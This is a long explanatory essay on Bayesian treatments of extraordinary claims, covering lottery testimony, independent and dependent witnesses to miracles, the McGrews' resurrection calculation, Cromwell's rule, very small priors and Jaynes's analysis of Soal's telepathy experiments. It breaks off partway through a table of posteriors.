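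In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 2* (2012), Lowder, who writes for the Secular Frontier blog, had answered an earlier objection of Craig's. Craig had argued that if we weighed an event's improbability only against the reliability of the testimony, we would have to doubt many things that everyone accepts. He said it matters how probable the evidence would be if the event had not happened. Lowder agrees with this but denies that it is an objection. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so the Bayesian form of the maxim already takes it into account. He adds that the calculation is the same whether or not we call the claim extraordinary.

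Richard Carrier, a critic of Craig's work on the resurrection, gives two replies to the lottery example. He argues that lottery wins are an ordinary kind of event, with thousands of reliably documented cases, while nobody has reliably documented a resurrection. He also argues that the news report is very strong evidence, because the media almost never announce a false winner. He puts the rate of such errors much lower than the probability that any individual will win.

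If Carrier means the share of announcements that name the wrong person, nobody could tell from a record of thousands of wins that it is below one in 320 million. But he does not need a rate that low. If one announcement in 1,000 named the wrong person, and the errors were spread evenly over 320 million ticket-holders, the probability of falsely naming this particular ticket-holder would be about one in 320 billion.

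His other reply fails for a ticket-holder who says he has won the lottery. The ticket-holder is also reporting an ordinary kind of event, and we still shouldn't take his word for it. People often win, so somebody has probably won, but that is little evidence that this man has.

Craig and Carrier both accept Bayes's rule, as Craig says. They disagree about the resurrection because they disagree about how probable the evidence would be if Jesus had not risen. Craig thinks it extremely improbable that we would have the reports of an empty tomb, the appearances of Jesus and the disciples' belief in that case. Carrier thinks that lies, errors, delusions and legends could account for such evidence. The lottery example cannot settle this, because the rate at which broadcasters name the wrong winner is no guide to how often people come to believe in a resurrection that did not happen.

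### Strong evidence in ordinary life

Xu's post about his name, *Strong Evidence is Common*, gives other examples. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is "tremendous evidence" that the city is the capital, and the output of a mathematics program is enormous evidence for the value of an expression. In these cases, as with the lottery, there are many possible wrong answers and usually little reason for the source to give any particular one. Xu also mentions a person who says "I can juggle". There is only one way to lie about that, so the evidence must be strong because people seldom make a false boast that a listener can ask them to prove.

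In the parody *Weak Evidence is Common*, the author is asked whether he is evil and answers "no". If the prior odds that a person is evil are 1 to 10, and a listener would lower them no further than 1 to 20 after hearing the answer, then the answer provides at most about one bit of evidence. Even that would require about half of evil people to admit they are evil, but most of them would also say "no".

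One reply to Xu's post points out that the listener would have been suspicious if he had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. The reply borrows the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between merely unlikely claims and "fishy" ones. A claim is fishy if some rival explanation, itself not wildly improbable, would make the same evidence likely. A stranger's real name is merely unlikely beforehand, but a famous name is fishy because people who joke or lie about their names tend to choose famous ones.

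In another reply, Marcello Herreshoff describes a limit on such evidence. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, no inspection of a licence can make us more than 99.9% certain who its owner is. The newspaper has the same limit. Its report provides about 33.7 bits of evidence. The first 23.7 bring one result out of nearly 14 million up to even odds, and the other ten raise the probability to 99.9%. Reading the page again adds nothing, so greater certainty requires a source with different errors, such as the lottery's own website.

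Xu's example of a stock trader is less convincing. He assumes that perhaps 1% of traders are profitable, and says that to be 50% sure of being one of them, a trader needs only a likelihood ratio of 200, which "might be easy to get". A ratio of 99 would be enough, but an excellent year isn't necessarily evidence that strong, because a trader can also have one by luck. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that a strategy that does well for a year will probably do no better than average in the next, and that studies of hedge funds have found it extremely difficult to identify managers who consistently outperform.

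### What makes a claim extraordinary

If a low prior were enough to make a claim extraordinary, every lottery result would be extraordinary, and so would most detailed statements. Adding detail to a claim lowers its probability, whether the claim is about a lottery or advanced AI. In *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, the philosopher Dan Baras compares a die that lands 1642346124 in ten throws with one that lands 5555555555. Each sequence has a probability of one in 60,466,176 if the die is fair, but only the row of fives seems to need an explanation.

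Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, attribute to George Schlesinger the view that an event is surprising only if both the particular outcome and the kind of event are improbable. This explains why nobody is surprised that someone won the lottery. But the same event belongs to many kinds. The sequence 1642346124 is one of a great many jumbled sequences, and also one of only 216 that begin 1642346. To choose the right kind, we need to know already which features matter.

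In *Probability and Evidence*, Paul Horwich argues that an improbable event is surprising only if its happening makes the circumstances we had assumed substantially less probable. Suppose one die in a million has a hidden weight that makes it land on five every time. Ten fives in a row raise the odds that the die is weighted from one in a million to about 60 to 1. The sequence 1642346124 rules this weighting out and gives us no reason to doubt that the die is fair. We could imagine a device that forces exactly that sequence, but its prior probability is tiny because devices for the 60 million other sequences are equally plausible. Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) summarises Horwich's view as requiring that the rival assumptions not be extremely improbable themselves.

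Baras finds two different requirements in Horwich. One is that the event must cast doubt on our assumptions, and the other is that some rival explanation must make the event probable. An event can meet the second without casting much doubt on our assumptions. Suppose we are 99.9% sure of our assumptions, the only rival would make the event 90% probable, and the event had a 1% probability overall. Once it happens, we should still be 91% sure of our assumptions. Horwich told Baras that casting doubt was his official account.

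Schlesinger and Harker object that if we had conclusive evidence that the die was fair, ten fives would surprise us even more. Baras replies that they are talking about the feeling of surprise. Someone who wins a million dollars is astonished but has no reason to think it was anything other than chance. When a coin has come up heads a thousand times, another head surprises nobody, but it still needs an explanation. Baras and Na'aman also argue that surprise depends partly on how much an event matters to the person. If they are right, the feeling is a poor guide to how much evidence a claim needs. Baras rejects both accounts drawn from Horwich and doubts whether anyone has found an adequate one.

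Horwich's idea about doubting the circumstances does separate the two lottery reports, though. The probability that the newspaper has printed the result correctly is 99.9% both before and after we read the numbers. The probability that the ticket-holder will tell the truth about his ticket is also 99.9% before he speaks, but it falls to less than 1 in 10,000 once he says that he has won.

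## Several witnesses to one miracle

The English mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*, part of which Earman reprints from the 1838 edition, that enough witnesses could establish a miracle. Babbage accepted Hume's maxim but thought testimony could meet it, because the probability that independent witnesses all give the same false report shrinks with every witness.

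### Babbage's calculation

Babbage imagines witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and are strangers to each other. Out of 10,000 statements, two such witnesses would both be right 9,801 times, disagree 198 times, and both be wrong once. Six of them would all be wrong about once in a trillion statements. Babbage put the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to one, which makes an error by all six witnesses five times as improbable as the miracle.

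He warned that this was only an illustration and gave a fuller calculation in a note. If m people have died and none has come back, he takes the probability that the next one will as 1/(m + 2). Suppose n witnesses, each of whom tells ten truths for every falsehood, agree that someone has come back. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, so the posterior odds are 10ⁿ/(m + 1). If m is a trillion, which is far more than the number of people who have ever died, twelve witnesses make the odds almost exactly even and thirteen make them ten to one. Price's interpretation of Hume's maxim counts the rarity of the event twice and would require 25 witnesses.

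Babbage concluded that, for any amount of contrary experience, some finite number of witnesses would outweigh it if they tell the truth more often than not and do not collude. He left collusion out of the calculation because he thought people had not yet collected enough facts about it.

### Conditional independence

Earman restates the result in modern terms. Let each of n witnesses report the miracle M with probability p if it happened and probability q if it did not. If their reports are conditionally independent, then

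P(M | all n reports) / P(not M | all n reports) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × (p/q)ⁿ.

Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the miracle happened, learning that one witness reported it does not change the probability that the other did. This must hold whether or not the miracle happened. Before we know, the reports of good witnesses are not independent, because the first makes the miracle more probable, which makes the second report more probable too. Conditional independence requires that the reports have no other connection.

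Whenever p exceeds q, enough witnesses can bring any prior above zero as close to certainty as we like, even if none of them is reliable in the ordinary sense. Suppose each would report a miracle 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it did not. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but 35 of them would outweigh odds of a million to one against the miracle. If p equals q, no number of reports changes the probability, and if q exceeds p, each report makes the miracle less probable.

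Without Bayes's rule, it is easy to combine reports wrongly. An anonymous 1699 essay in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* argued that if one report gives an event a probability of a, then N reports reduce the probability that it did not happen to (1 − a)ᴺ. But suppose two people who have not seen a tossed coin both guess heads. After either guess alone, the probability of heads is one half, so the essay's rule gives three quarters after both, when it should still be one half.

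Conditional independence matters most if there was no miracle. Suppose five witnesses would each report a miracle 99% of the time if it happened and 1% of the time if it did not. If the miracle happened, all five will probably report it, whether or not they are independent. If it did not happen, the probability of five false reports is one in 10 billion if the witnesses are independent, but could be as high as 1% if they are not, because whatever misleads one of them might mislead them all.

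### The limit set by a shared error

Suppose that a rumour or a conjuring trick could mislead all the witnesses at once. Let c be the probability that, with no miracle, one such fault leads every one of them to report it. There may be other ways for all of them to be wrong, so the probability of the reports if there was no miracle is at least c. The probability of the reports if there was a miracle is at most 1. Therefore

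P(all reports | M) / P(all reports | not M) ≤ 1/c.

This limit holds for any number of witnesses. The table uses the same witnesses as before. The last column adds a shared error with probability one in 10,000, while the witnesses' other mistakes remain independent.

| Witnesses | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 98 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 4,901 |
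| 3 | 970,299 | 9,607 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 9,510 |
| 100 | about 10 to the power 200 | 3,660 |

If the prior is one in a million, five independent witnesses make the miracle almost certain, with odds of about 9,500 to 1. Allowing for the shared error, though it is very unlikely, reduces the likelihood ratio of their combined testimony from about ten billion to about ten thousand, and the probability of the miracle is then just under 1%.

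The second witness multiplies the ratio by about 50, the third by about two, and the fourth adds nothing. If four witnesses agree and there was no miracle, the shared fault is almost certainly responsible, and it would have produced a fifth report too. With a hundred witnesses the ratio falls, because a hundred people who are each right 99% of the time would all report a real miracle only 37% of the time, while the shared fault always makes them all report one.

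### Thirteen disciples

Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2009), in *The Argument from Miracles*, use the product formula to measure the evidence for the resurrection of Jesus. They count three bodies of testimony. They give a Bayes factor of 100 to the report by a group of women that the tomb was empty and that they had seen Jesus alive. The testimony of thirteen men, the twelve apostles and James the brother of Jesus, gets a factor of 1,000 for each man. The conversion of Paul, who had persecuted Christians, gets another 1,000. The total is

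10² × 10³⁹ × 10³ = 10⁴⁴,

which they say would raise a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰ to a posterior above 0.9999. Daniel Bonevac, in another paper called *The Argument from Miracles*, cites their figure as 10⁴³, but the McGrews' own paper has 10⁴⁴. The thirteen men supply 39 of the 44 powers of ten, so nearly everything depends on whether we may multiply their factors together.

The McGrews' evidence includes the disciples' willingness to die for what they said. The McGrews argue that conspirators would have recanted, and that hallucinations would have had to be detailed, affect more than a dozen people at once, fit together, and recur over more than a month. They also assume that the gospels come from disciples or people who knew them, and that the accounts of the risen Jesus record what the disciples claimed. They admit that the calculation "tells us little" if these assumptions are false.

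They quote the statistician William Kruskal's warning, "Do not multiply lightly", and concede that independence among the thirteen "almost certainly breaks down". But they argue that the true factor is then larger than 10³⁹. Dependence lowers the factor only if the testimonies raise one another's probability more without a resurrection than with one. News that one witness had been executed would frighten the others, and it would frighten them more if they knew that their story was false. Encouragement from the other witnesses to stand firm would also work better on men who had seen something than on liars.

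This is a good answer to the theory that the disciples made the story up, but a weaker one to the theory that they shared a sincere mistake. No matter how the testimonies depend on one another, a factor of 10³⁹ requires the probability that all thirteen would testify as they did without a resurrection to be 10⁻³⁹ or less. That is less than the probability of winning a lottery with 14 million possible results five times in a row, and it has to include the probability of every shared error that could have led to the same testimony.

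The McGrews discuss two explanations that would account for the testimony as well as a resurrection would. In one, all thirteen had similar and completely convincing hallucinations, and in the other, God sent them such experiences although Jesus was still dead. The McGrews dismiss both as having negligible probability. They give no number for the second except an upper limit of 0.001, which shows only that the factor for the disciples is above 1,000. To keep 10³⁹, they would need to show that this probability is smaller by another 36 powers of ten.

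Elsewhere they consider a far-fetched hypothesis that has a probability of one in a million and would guarantee some piece of evidence. They call it hopeless as a way of explaining the evidence without a resurrection. It would hardly affect a Bayes factor of 1,000, but it would reduce a factor of 10³⁹ to no more than a million.

If the factor for the disciples' testimony were limited to a million, the evidence would still be strong. With the McGrews' factors for the women and Paul, the total would be 10¹¹. Bonevac estimates the prior of a resurrection at one in 10 billion, and a factor of 10¹¹ would then make it ten times as probable as not. Someone who puts the prior at 10⁻⁴⁰ would be almost as sure as before that it did not happen. The limit therefore shows that the McGrews' evidence can't overcome nearly as low a prior as they say, but not that they are wrong about the resurrection.

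### How critics and defenders have answered

Before the McGrews multiplied the parts of the evidence, two philosophers had estimated it as a whole. Richard Swinburne, who defends the resurrection, put the probability of the evidence at 1 in 1,000 if there was no resurrection. Michael Martin, a critic, replaced this with 1 in 500, which he still thought absurdly low. The Bayes factor can therefore be at most 1,000 on Swinburne's estimate and 500 on Martin's. The McGrews reply that splitting the evidence into parts and multiplying them shows both probabilities to be far too high. But if the parts share an error, an estimate of the whole may be more reliable because it can allow for that error, which the product cannot do.

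Bonevac reaches his conclusion with much smaller numbers. He supposes that a witness would report a resurrection 99% of the time if it happened and 10% if it did not. From his prior of one in 10 billion, ten independent witnesses make the resurrection 47% probable and twelve make it 99% probable. He answers the objection that the disciples influenced each other by arguing that small differences between the gospels indicate independence, and that the apostles had strong reasons to recant anything they were unsure of. He also cites William Paley, an early critic of Hume, who imagined twelve honest men each refusing in turn to take back their story under torture. A referee objected that this would be evidence of strong conviction, not of independence. Bonevac replied that the apostles each died alone. The referee seems right, since men who had made the same honest mistake years earlier would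 also stand by it separately.

*Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) has the same limitation. Its model uses the number of witnesses and how long they keep to their story to assess whether they are sincere. Long persistence makes fraud less probable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the witnesses are sincerely mistaken.

The texts themselves could also introduce a shared error. If the stories grew as people retold them, the gospels could attribute accounts to several witnesses who never gave them, and the women's testimony and the disciples' would be unreliable for the same reason. In the blog post *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection*, a critic objects that defenders first use ordinary evidence to show that the gospel writers were reliable, and then don't revise that judgment however unlikely the event the writers report. An improbable report can itself be a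 reason to doubt its source, as with the ticket-holder who claimed to have won the lottery.

The McGrews defend the reliability of the gospels at length in later books. In September 2025 they added a note withdrawing their endorsement of the scholar Gary Habermas's research on what most experts accept. They had relied on it for the claim that scholars widely agree on what the disciples said they saw. They now think it "highly doubtful" that most liberal and sceptical scholars would grant this, but they say their argument does not depend crucially on it. A second note, from December 2025, refers readers to a newer essay by Lydia McGrew for a fuller treatment of independence.

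### When another witness adds evidence

The value of an extra report depends on how likely we were to get it anyway, given the reports we already have. For a second report T₂ after a first report T₁, the likelihood ratio is

P(T₂ | M and T₁) / P(T₂ | not M and T₁).

If the second witness is only repeating the first, he would say the same thing whether or not the miracle happened, so the likelihood ratio for his report is 1. His report is evidence to the extent that it could have contradicted the first report if that report was false.

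Laplace gives an example of two witnesses, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers. Unless they have agreed on a lie, they would seldom pick the same wrong number, so the odds that they are right are 2,079 to 1. If the urn holds only two numbers, the odds fall to 21 to 1. The number of possible false reports therefore matters when witnesses agree, as it did for a single report. If the witnesses had secretly agreed on a false number, the larger urn would no longer raise the odds.

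Small discrepancies between witnesses can help rule out collusion. The McGrews treat them as evidence against it, and cite the legal scholar Thomas Starkie, who thought such differences matter little. But people who made the same mistake may remember it differently, so discrepancies do not rule out every shared error. Paul's testimony probably adds more than another apostle's would, because he was an enemy of the group and says he did not get his belief from them. Grief for a dead teacher might have misled all the apostles, but not Paul.

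Earman says he would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people reported them. Many people who say aliens took them draw similar creatures and describe similar medical examinations. He suspects that television and the press account for the resemblance, and allows that people may have an inborn tendency to such experiences. More reports of the same kind would not rule out either explanation. A piece of a flying saucer would sway him, because neither explanation would account for it.

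## Priors that no evidence can move

The piece of a flying saucer that would sway Earman about alien abductions would not sway someone who gave them a probability of zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley made this point with the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. In a passage that Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces, he recommends giving the idea a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because anyone who gave it zero would remain unmoved by "an army of astronauts returning with samples of the said cheese". With a prior of one in a million, four independent samples could raise that probability to 99%, just as four good observations could for Deming's floating lead.

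In Bayes's rule the prior, P(H), multiplies the top of the fraction, so if it is 0, no evidence E can raise the posterior above 0. If E could not have happened without H, then P(E), the bottom of the fraction, is also 0, and the rule gives 0/0, which is undefined. Measured in bits, a probability of zero is infinitely far below even odds, so on this scale Price was literally right that there is "an infinite difference" between impossibilities and improbabilities. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the corresponding point that nobody who starts from finite odds can reach certainty after a finite number of ordinary observations.

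### Cromwell's rule

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed adding to the axioms of probability a requirement that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. He named this Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (quoted in *Cromwell's Law*, on the Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty). The rule exempts matters of logic, so Lindley sees nothing wrong with being certain of the millionth digit of pi after a long and accurate calculation.

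People who give a claim probability zero usually do so without saying it, by leaving the claim out of their assumptions. Lindley imagines a scientist who is certain that a sequence of 0s and 1s behaves like the tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred 0s in a row, she still gives a 1 probability one half on the next toss, because she gave every other bias probability zero. A second scientist allows for any bias and so learns from the 0s. But if the sequence alternates strictly between 0 and 1, he also keeps giving a 1 probability one half, because he has not allowed for each result depending on the last. Lindley recommends working with a simple model while giving some probability to wider ones, so that unexpected data can show the simple one to be wrong.

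Hume sometimes wrote as if miracles had a probability of zero, though his defenders deny that he gave them one. The Jansenists, a Catholic movement in France, had reported miracles with many witnesses. Hume asked what he could set against these witnesses except the events' "absolute impossibility or miraculous nature", and thought this enough. Earman finds the same habit in John Stuart Mill, who tried to defend Hume. Mill held that once the evidence for a law of causation is complete, we should totally disbelieve any alleged fact that contradicts it. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* calls someone with a prior that no evidence can move a "dogmatic experimenter", and advises such people not to waste their time on experiments.

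### How low experience can push a prior

Cromwell's rule forbids zero, but it permits any number above it. It remains to ask how small a prior experience can justify.

Bayes considered a process that gives a particular result with the same unknown chance, p, on every trial. Knowing nothing else about it, he gave equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1. The probability of n such results in a row is pⁿ, and its average over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). This average can be found without calculus by picking n + 1 numbers at random between 0 and 1 and calling the first one p. Each of the other n numbers represents a trial, which gives the result if its number is below p. All n trials give the result only if p is the largest of the n + 1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n + 1) because each number is equally likely to be the largest.

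By the same argument, the probability of n + 1 such results in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing, the probability that the next trial gives the result, after n that did, is

(n + 1)/(n + 2),

and the probability of an exception is 1/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which people usually credit to Laplace.

Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun set and then return. Price gave odds of 3 to 1 that another return is at least as probable as not. The rule of succession instead gives the probability that the sun will return the next time, which is 2/3. After a million returns, the probability that it will fail to return the next time is about one in a million.

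After n conforming trials, the probability that the next r will all conform is (n + 1)/(n + r + 1). With Laplace's five thousand years of sunrises, the probability that the sun will fail to rise at least once in the coming year is about one in 5,000. Price wrote that we are less certain that the tides and sunrises will continue for another year than that Alexander the Great existed, and on this calculation he was probably right. The calculation, like Laplace's own figure, leaves out what we know about why the sun rises.

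As r grows, the probability of no exception in the next r cases falls towards zero. Price accepted this. He thought that if a solid had shown the same face in a million throws, there was still no probability that it would never show another. On Earman's reading, Hume went from uniform experience to a law with probability 1, while Bayes and Price could never give a law that covers infinitely many cases any probability above 0. They could not because their equal weights spread the probability over all values of p and leave none for p = 1 exactly, the hypothesis that the law has no exceptions.

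Earman thinks it reasonable to give the law a positive prior. Under the law, n uniform cases have probability 1, and under Bayes's equal weights they have probability 1/(n + 1), so they favour the law by a ratio of n + 1. If the law starts at one in a thousand, a million uniform cases make it about a thousand times as probable as not, and the chance that the next case is an exception is about one in a billion. If the law starts at one half, the chance of an exception is about one in a trillion. With a positive prior on the law, this chance falls roughly as 1/n², whereas with equal weights alone it falls as 1/n.

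Another difficulty is that most of Hume's "uniform experience" consists of what other people have told us. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* takes n reports of a common event and one report of an uncommon event, and uses them to estimate both how rare the uncommon event is and how rare false reports are. As n grows, the probability that the uncommon event happened approaches one half rather than zero, because a long run of uniform reports is equally strong evidence that exceptions are rare and that witnesses are reliable.

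This assumes that people are as likely to misreport an ordinary event as an extraordinary one, which is doubtful for stories they enjoy telling. The paper also considers earlier reports of the uncommon event that turned out to be false, and concludes that they have little effect, since after three of them the probability is still about 0.2. In general, after l known false reports, its formulas give 1/(l + 2) when n is large, which is the rule of succession again. Fifty known false reports therefore reduce the probability to about 2%, and most kinds of miracle have many known false reports.

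### The price of a very small prior

A team of psychologists gave precognition a prior of one in 10²⁰, which is about 66 bits below even odds. If we gave the same prior to the hypothesis that a coin has two heads, the coin would have to land heads 67 times in a row before we should think the hypothesis more probable than not.

Suppose a source would report that a claim is true once in a million times if the claim were false. The report can then multiply the claim's odds by at most a million, or about 20 bits, so a claim that starts at one in 10²⁰ can rise no higher than one in 10¹⁴. To bring the claim to even odds, a single source would have to make the false report no more than once in 10²⁰ times. By the rule of succession, we would need about 10²⁰ occasions without a false report to establish that rate from the source's record alone. Four such sources with otherwise independent errors could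 supply up to 80 bits, enough to make the claim more likely than not, but only if the probability of an error shared by all four is below about one in 10²⁰.

Someone who tosses a coin 67 times and reads out the results is also reporting a sequence with a prior of about one in 10²⁰. We believe her because, as with the printed lottery result, a mistaken report would be very unlikely to give that particular sequence. A claim that is simply true or false lacks this advantage, so a person can obey Cromwell's rule and still hold a prior that no actual witness or instrument could overcome.

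Arguing by elimination has a similar limit. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* considers an observation that no known natural process can explain, which leaves aliens or an undiscovered natural process. If the prior probability that such a process could explain the observation is 1%, the odds in favour of aliens cannot exceed 99 to 1, however good the data are.

### Can every possibility have a positive probability?

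*Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) gives a later statement of Cromwell's rule, under which A can have probability 1 given B only if A follows logically from B. A fair coin tossed forever seems to break this rule. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ. The probability that every toss lands heads must be smaller than all of these numbers, so if it is a real number, it is zero. Yet endless heads are logically possible. The same is true of every other endless sequence, although one of the sequences must occur.

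Any assignment of probabilities must give some endless sequences a probability of zero. At most nine mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability above one tenth, at most 99 can each have one above one hundredth, and so on. One could therefore write all the outcomes with positive probability in a numbered list, but there are too many endless sequences for any such list, even an infinite one. The philosopher Alan Hájek is among those who reject the demand that every possible outcome have a positive probability.

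One way to avoid a prior of zero is to use infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) gives every endless sequence of coin tosses the same infinitesimal probability. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had argued in 2007 that this cannot work. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss after the first does. Since the first toss is fair and independent of the others, x = y/2. But the tosses after the first are also an endless series of fair tosses at one-second intervals, just like the whole series, so Williamson holds that y = x. Together the equations give x = x/2, which is true only if x is zero.

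The replies all deny that y equals x. *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* (2014) describes a model with an infinite number N of tosses. All heads then has probability 1/2ᴺ, and all heads after the first toss has twice that, because there is one toss fewer. *Non-Archimedean Probability* cites Ruth Weintraub's objection that Williamson has to renumber the tosses, which this kind of probability does not allow. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) adds that an unending list numbered 1, 2, 3, ... is already a mathematical model, and that the everyday idea of a vast number of tosses does not force us to adopt it. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) accepts that starting one toss later doubles the infinitesimal probability and that tossing twice as fast squares it. These answers are consistent but strange, because they give different probabilities to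 two series that no experiment could distinguish.

The green cheese example is unaffected by who is right about infinitesimals. An infinitesimal prior multiplied by any ordinary likelihood ratio is still infinitesimal, so the astronauts' evidence would not persuade someone who started with such a prior. Nobody ever observes an endless series of tosses, and every finite run has an ordinary positive probability. For a quantity that can take a continuous range of values, Lindley asked only that no whole interval of values get zero probability. Bayes's equal weights obey this weaker rule but still prevent anyone from coming to believe an exact law. To learn that a particular claim is true, one has to give it an ordinary positive probability at the start.

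### When opinions merge

Lindley argued that two people who obey Cromwell's rule will eventually agree, given suitable data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. It applies to two people who agree about which events have probability zero, however much they differ about the rest, and who watch the same unending stream of data. Their probabilities for everything still to come will converge, and each is certain beforehand that this will happen.

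The table shows the probability that each of three people assigns to a coin having two heads as they watch it land heads again and again. They all think the coin either has two heads or is fair, but they start with different priors.

| Heads in a row | Prior 1 in 10 | Prior 1 in a million | Prior 1 in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 51% | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
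| 80 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

The gaps between them in bits never change, but they eventually stop mattering because someone at 99.9% and someone at 99.9999% will act in much the same way. Before that, the evidence can move their probabilities further apart. The first two start at 10% and nearly zero, and after ten heads they are at 99% and 0.1%. The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes, so someone with a small enough prior can still disagree after any given number of tosses. Someone with a prior of zero doesn't meet the theorem's condition and will never agree with the others.

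Two people can agree about what will happen next but disagree about why. Suppose both give the two-headed coin one chance in a million. The first gives one chance in a thousand to a tosser who can force a fair coin to land heads, and the second gives that one chance in a billion. After a hundred heads, both confidently expect another. But the first thinks such a tosser is a thousand times as probable as a two-headed coin, and the second thinks the reverse. More heads will never settle their disagreement, but inspecting the coin would.

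The certainty in the theorem also depends on each person's own probabilities. Lindley describes a related result by the statistician Philip Dawid, that everyone who follows Bayes's rule is certain that, in the long run, the things they call 30% probable will happen 30% of the time. Even the scientist who has seen a hundred 0s and still expects a 1 with probability one half is certain of this, because she had given such a run almost no chance of happening.

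Lindley thinks that in science, experimenters who disagree at first do eventually reach a consensus. He adds that the probability of the data under each hypothesis is also a matter of judgement. Craig and Carrier disagree about these probabilities in the case of the resurrection, and with little new data to come, Bayes's theorem cannot help them resolve the disagreement.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

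Some very small probabilities come from scientific argument and not from counting cases. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe when a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. They answer that the report has estimated the probability only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

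P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. The second term, the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more probable explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. A report that calls the catastrophe impossible sets P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) may still be well above zero.

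Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of how often papers have serious flaws. A study of the medical literature estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues recognise that drug doses are an imperfect guide to physicists' calculations, but they doubt that people who assess risks are many orders of magnitude more careful than hospital staff. An argument can also fail because its theory or its model is inadequate, so the probability that it is sound is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T means that the theory is adequate,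 M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. The possibility of error also makes it harder to be sure of the millionth digit of pi than Lindley suggested.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk close to zero, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost every other possible value is higher. Correcting for possible flaws would hardly matter for a risk of 10%. A second argument that does not depend on the first can provide some reassurance, because it reduces the chance that both are wrong.

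The correction matters most for the smallest figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford about the safety of collider experiments. We learn hardly anything about the total probability from such a figure unless the chance of a flaw in the argument is almost unimaginably small, or the danger would be almost as unlikely even if the argument were flawed.

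But the chance that an argument is flawed is not a minimum for P(X), because the formula multiplies that chance by P(X | not A). Suppose someone calculates that a lottery ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning, and there is one chance in a thousand that she has the rules wrong. If the lottery actually draws from 59 numbers and not 49, the ticket has about one chance in 45 million. If an argument is flawed, we are left with whatever we would have believed without it, which for a lottery ticket is still a tiny probability of winning.

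The same calculation applies to anyone who gives an extraordinary claim a prior of one in 10²⁰ because it contradicts established theory. If there is one chance in a thousand that this reasoning is wrong, and one in a thousand that the claim is true in that case, the prior should be about one in a million, and the claim needs 20 bits of evidence rather than 66. A sceptic can argue that the second probability is far lower, but would have to do so without relying on the theory.

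## Experiments on telepathy and precognition

In the 1940s the British mathematician Samuel Soal tested whether people could tell which card somebody else was looking at. Soal and Bateman reported in 1954 that his star subject, Gloria Stewart, made 37,100 guesses, each with a one in five chance of being right. Chance alone should have given her about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of 77. She had 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that.

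### Jaynes on Mrs Stewart

The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses this result in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of his textbook on probability theory. He compares two hypotheses. On the first, she was guessing at random. On the second, telepathy made her right 25.36% of the time, the rate that fits her score best. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second is

(0.2536/0.2)⁹⁴¹⁰ × (0.7464/0.8)²⁷⁶⁹⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁶,

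or about 450 bits. Jaynes puts his own prior for telepathy at about one in 10 billion. If random guessing and telepathy were the only possibilities, he would have to be almost certain that Mrs Stewart was telepathic, with odds of about 10¹²⁶ to one.

Jaynes still doesn't believe she is telepathic, because her score has other possible explanations. Somebody may have made mistakes in the records or left out the days when she did badly. She may have fooled the experimenters with a small mirror, or the experimenters may have invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", intentional or not. Each would make the reported score about as likely as telepathy would, and he considers each more probable than telepathy before seeing the data.

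He gives no figure for deception. The table assumes one chance in 1,000.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the data, relative to the best fit | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99.9% | 10⁻¹³⁶ | 10⁻¹³³ |
| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
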